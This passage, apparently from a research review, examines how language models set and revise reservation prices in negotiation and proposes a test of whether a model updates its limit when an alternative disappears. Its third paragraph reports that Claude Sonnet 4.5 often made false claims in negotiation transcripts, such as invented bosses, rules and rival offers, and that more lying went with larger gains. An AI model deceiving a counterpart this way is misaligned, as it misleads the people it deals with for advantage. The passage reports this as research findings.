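A legal dispute shows why such cases could be much harder. Suppose someone claims 10,000, both sides give the claim a 50 per cent chance in court, and a trial would cost each of them 1,500. The claimant should accept any settlement above 5,000 − 1,500 = 3,500, and the defendant should pay up to 5,000 + 1,500 = 6,500. This zone of possible agreement exists only because of the trial costs. If the claimant instead thinks the chance of winning is 90 per cent, its minimum rises to 7,500, which is more than the defendant should pay, and the zone disappears.

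In a price test, no argument from the counterpart should change the model's limit. A claimant negotiating a settlement, however, should lower its limit if it learns of a serious weakness in its case, but not if it hears only confident talk. Tests of whether a model obeys a stated number can't show whether it would distinguish a real weakness from confident talk. Even in those tests, where the correct response was always to refuse, some sellers gave in to o3.

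Negotiators can also lie more easily about an alternative that the other side can't check. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 count false factual claims in the *PieArena* transcripts, including claims about a party's own BATNA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about one false claim for every two messages when only price was at stake, and one for every four when there were several terms. In the cases with several terms, each additional lie per message relative to the counterpart was associated with a gain of about 3 percentage points in share of the surplus. The count includes invented bosses and rules as well as invented alternatives, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a false rival bid.

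Fu and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which changing people's outside options moved their demands in the direction that theory predicts, though not to the predicted levels. Liang and Xu describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which human retailers bargained with language models acting as suppliers. The models behaved much as people do, but they bargained stably only when the experimenters specified their reservation profit. This gives reason to doubt that models would do as well if they had to work out that limit themselves.

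An experimenter could add one message to an existing price test to check whether a model adjusts its limit when its alternative changes. Suppose a model is selling a machine worth 4,000 to its owner, has a rival bid of 9,000, and rightly refuses an offer of 8,500. If it then learns that the rival bidder has withdrawn, 8,500 becomes a good offer. A model that still refuses everything below 9,000 is using its old limit.
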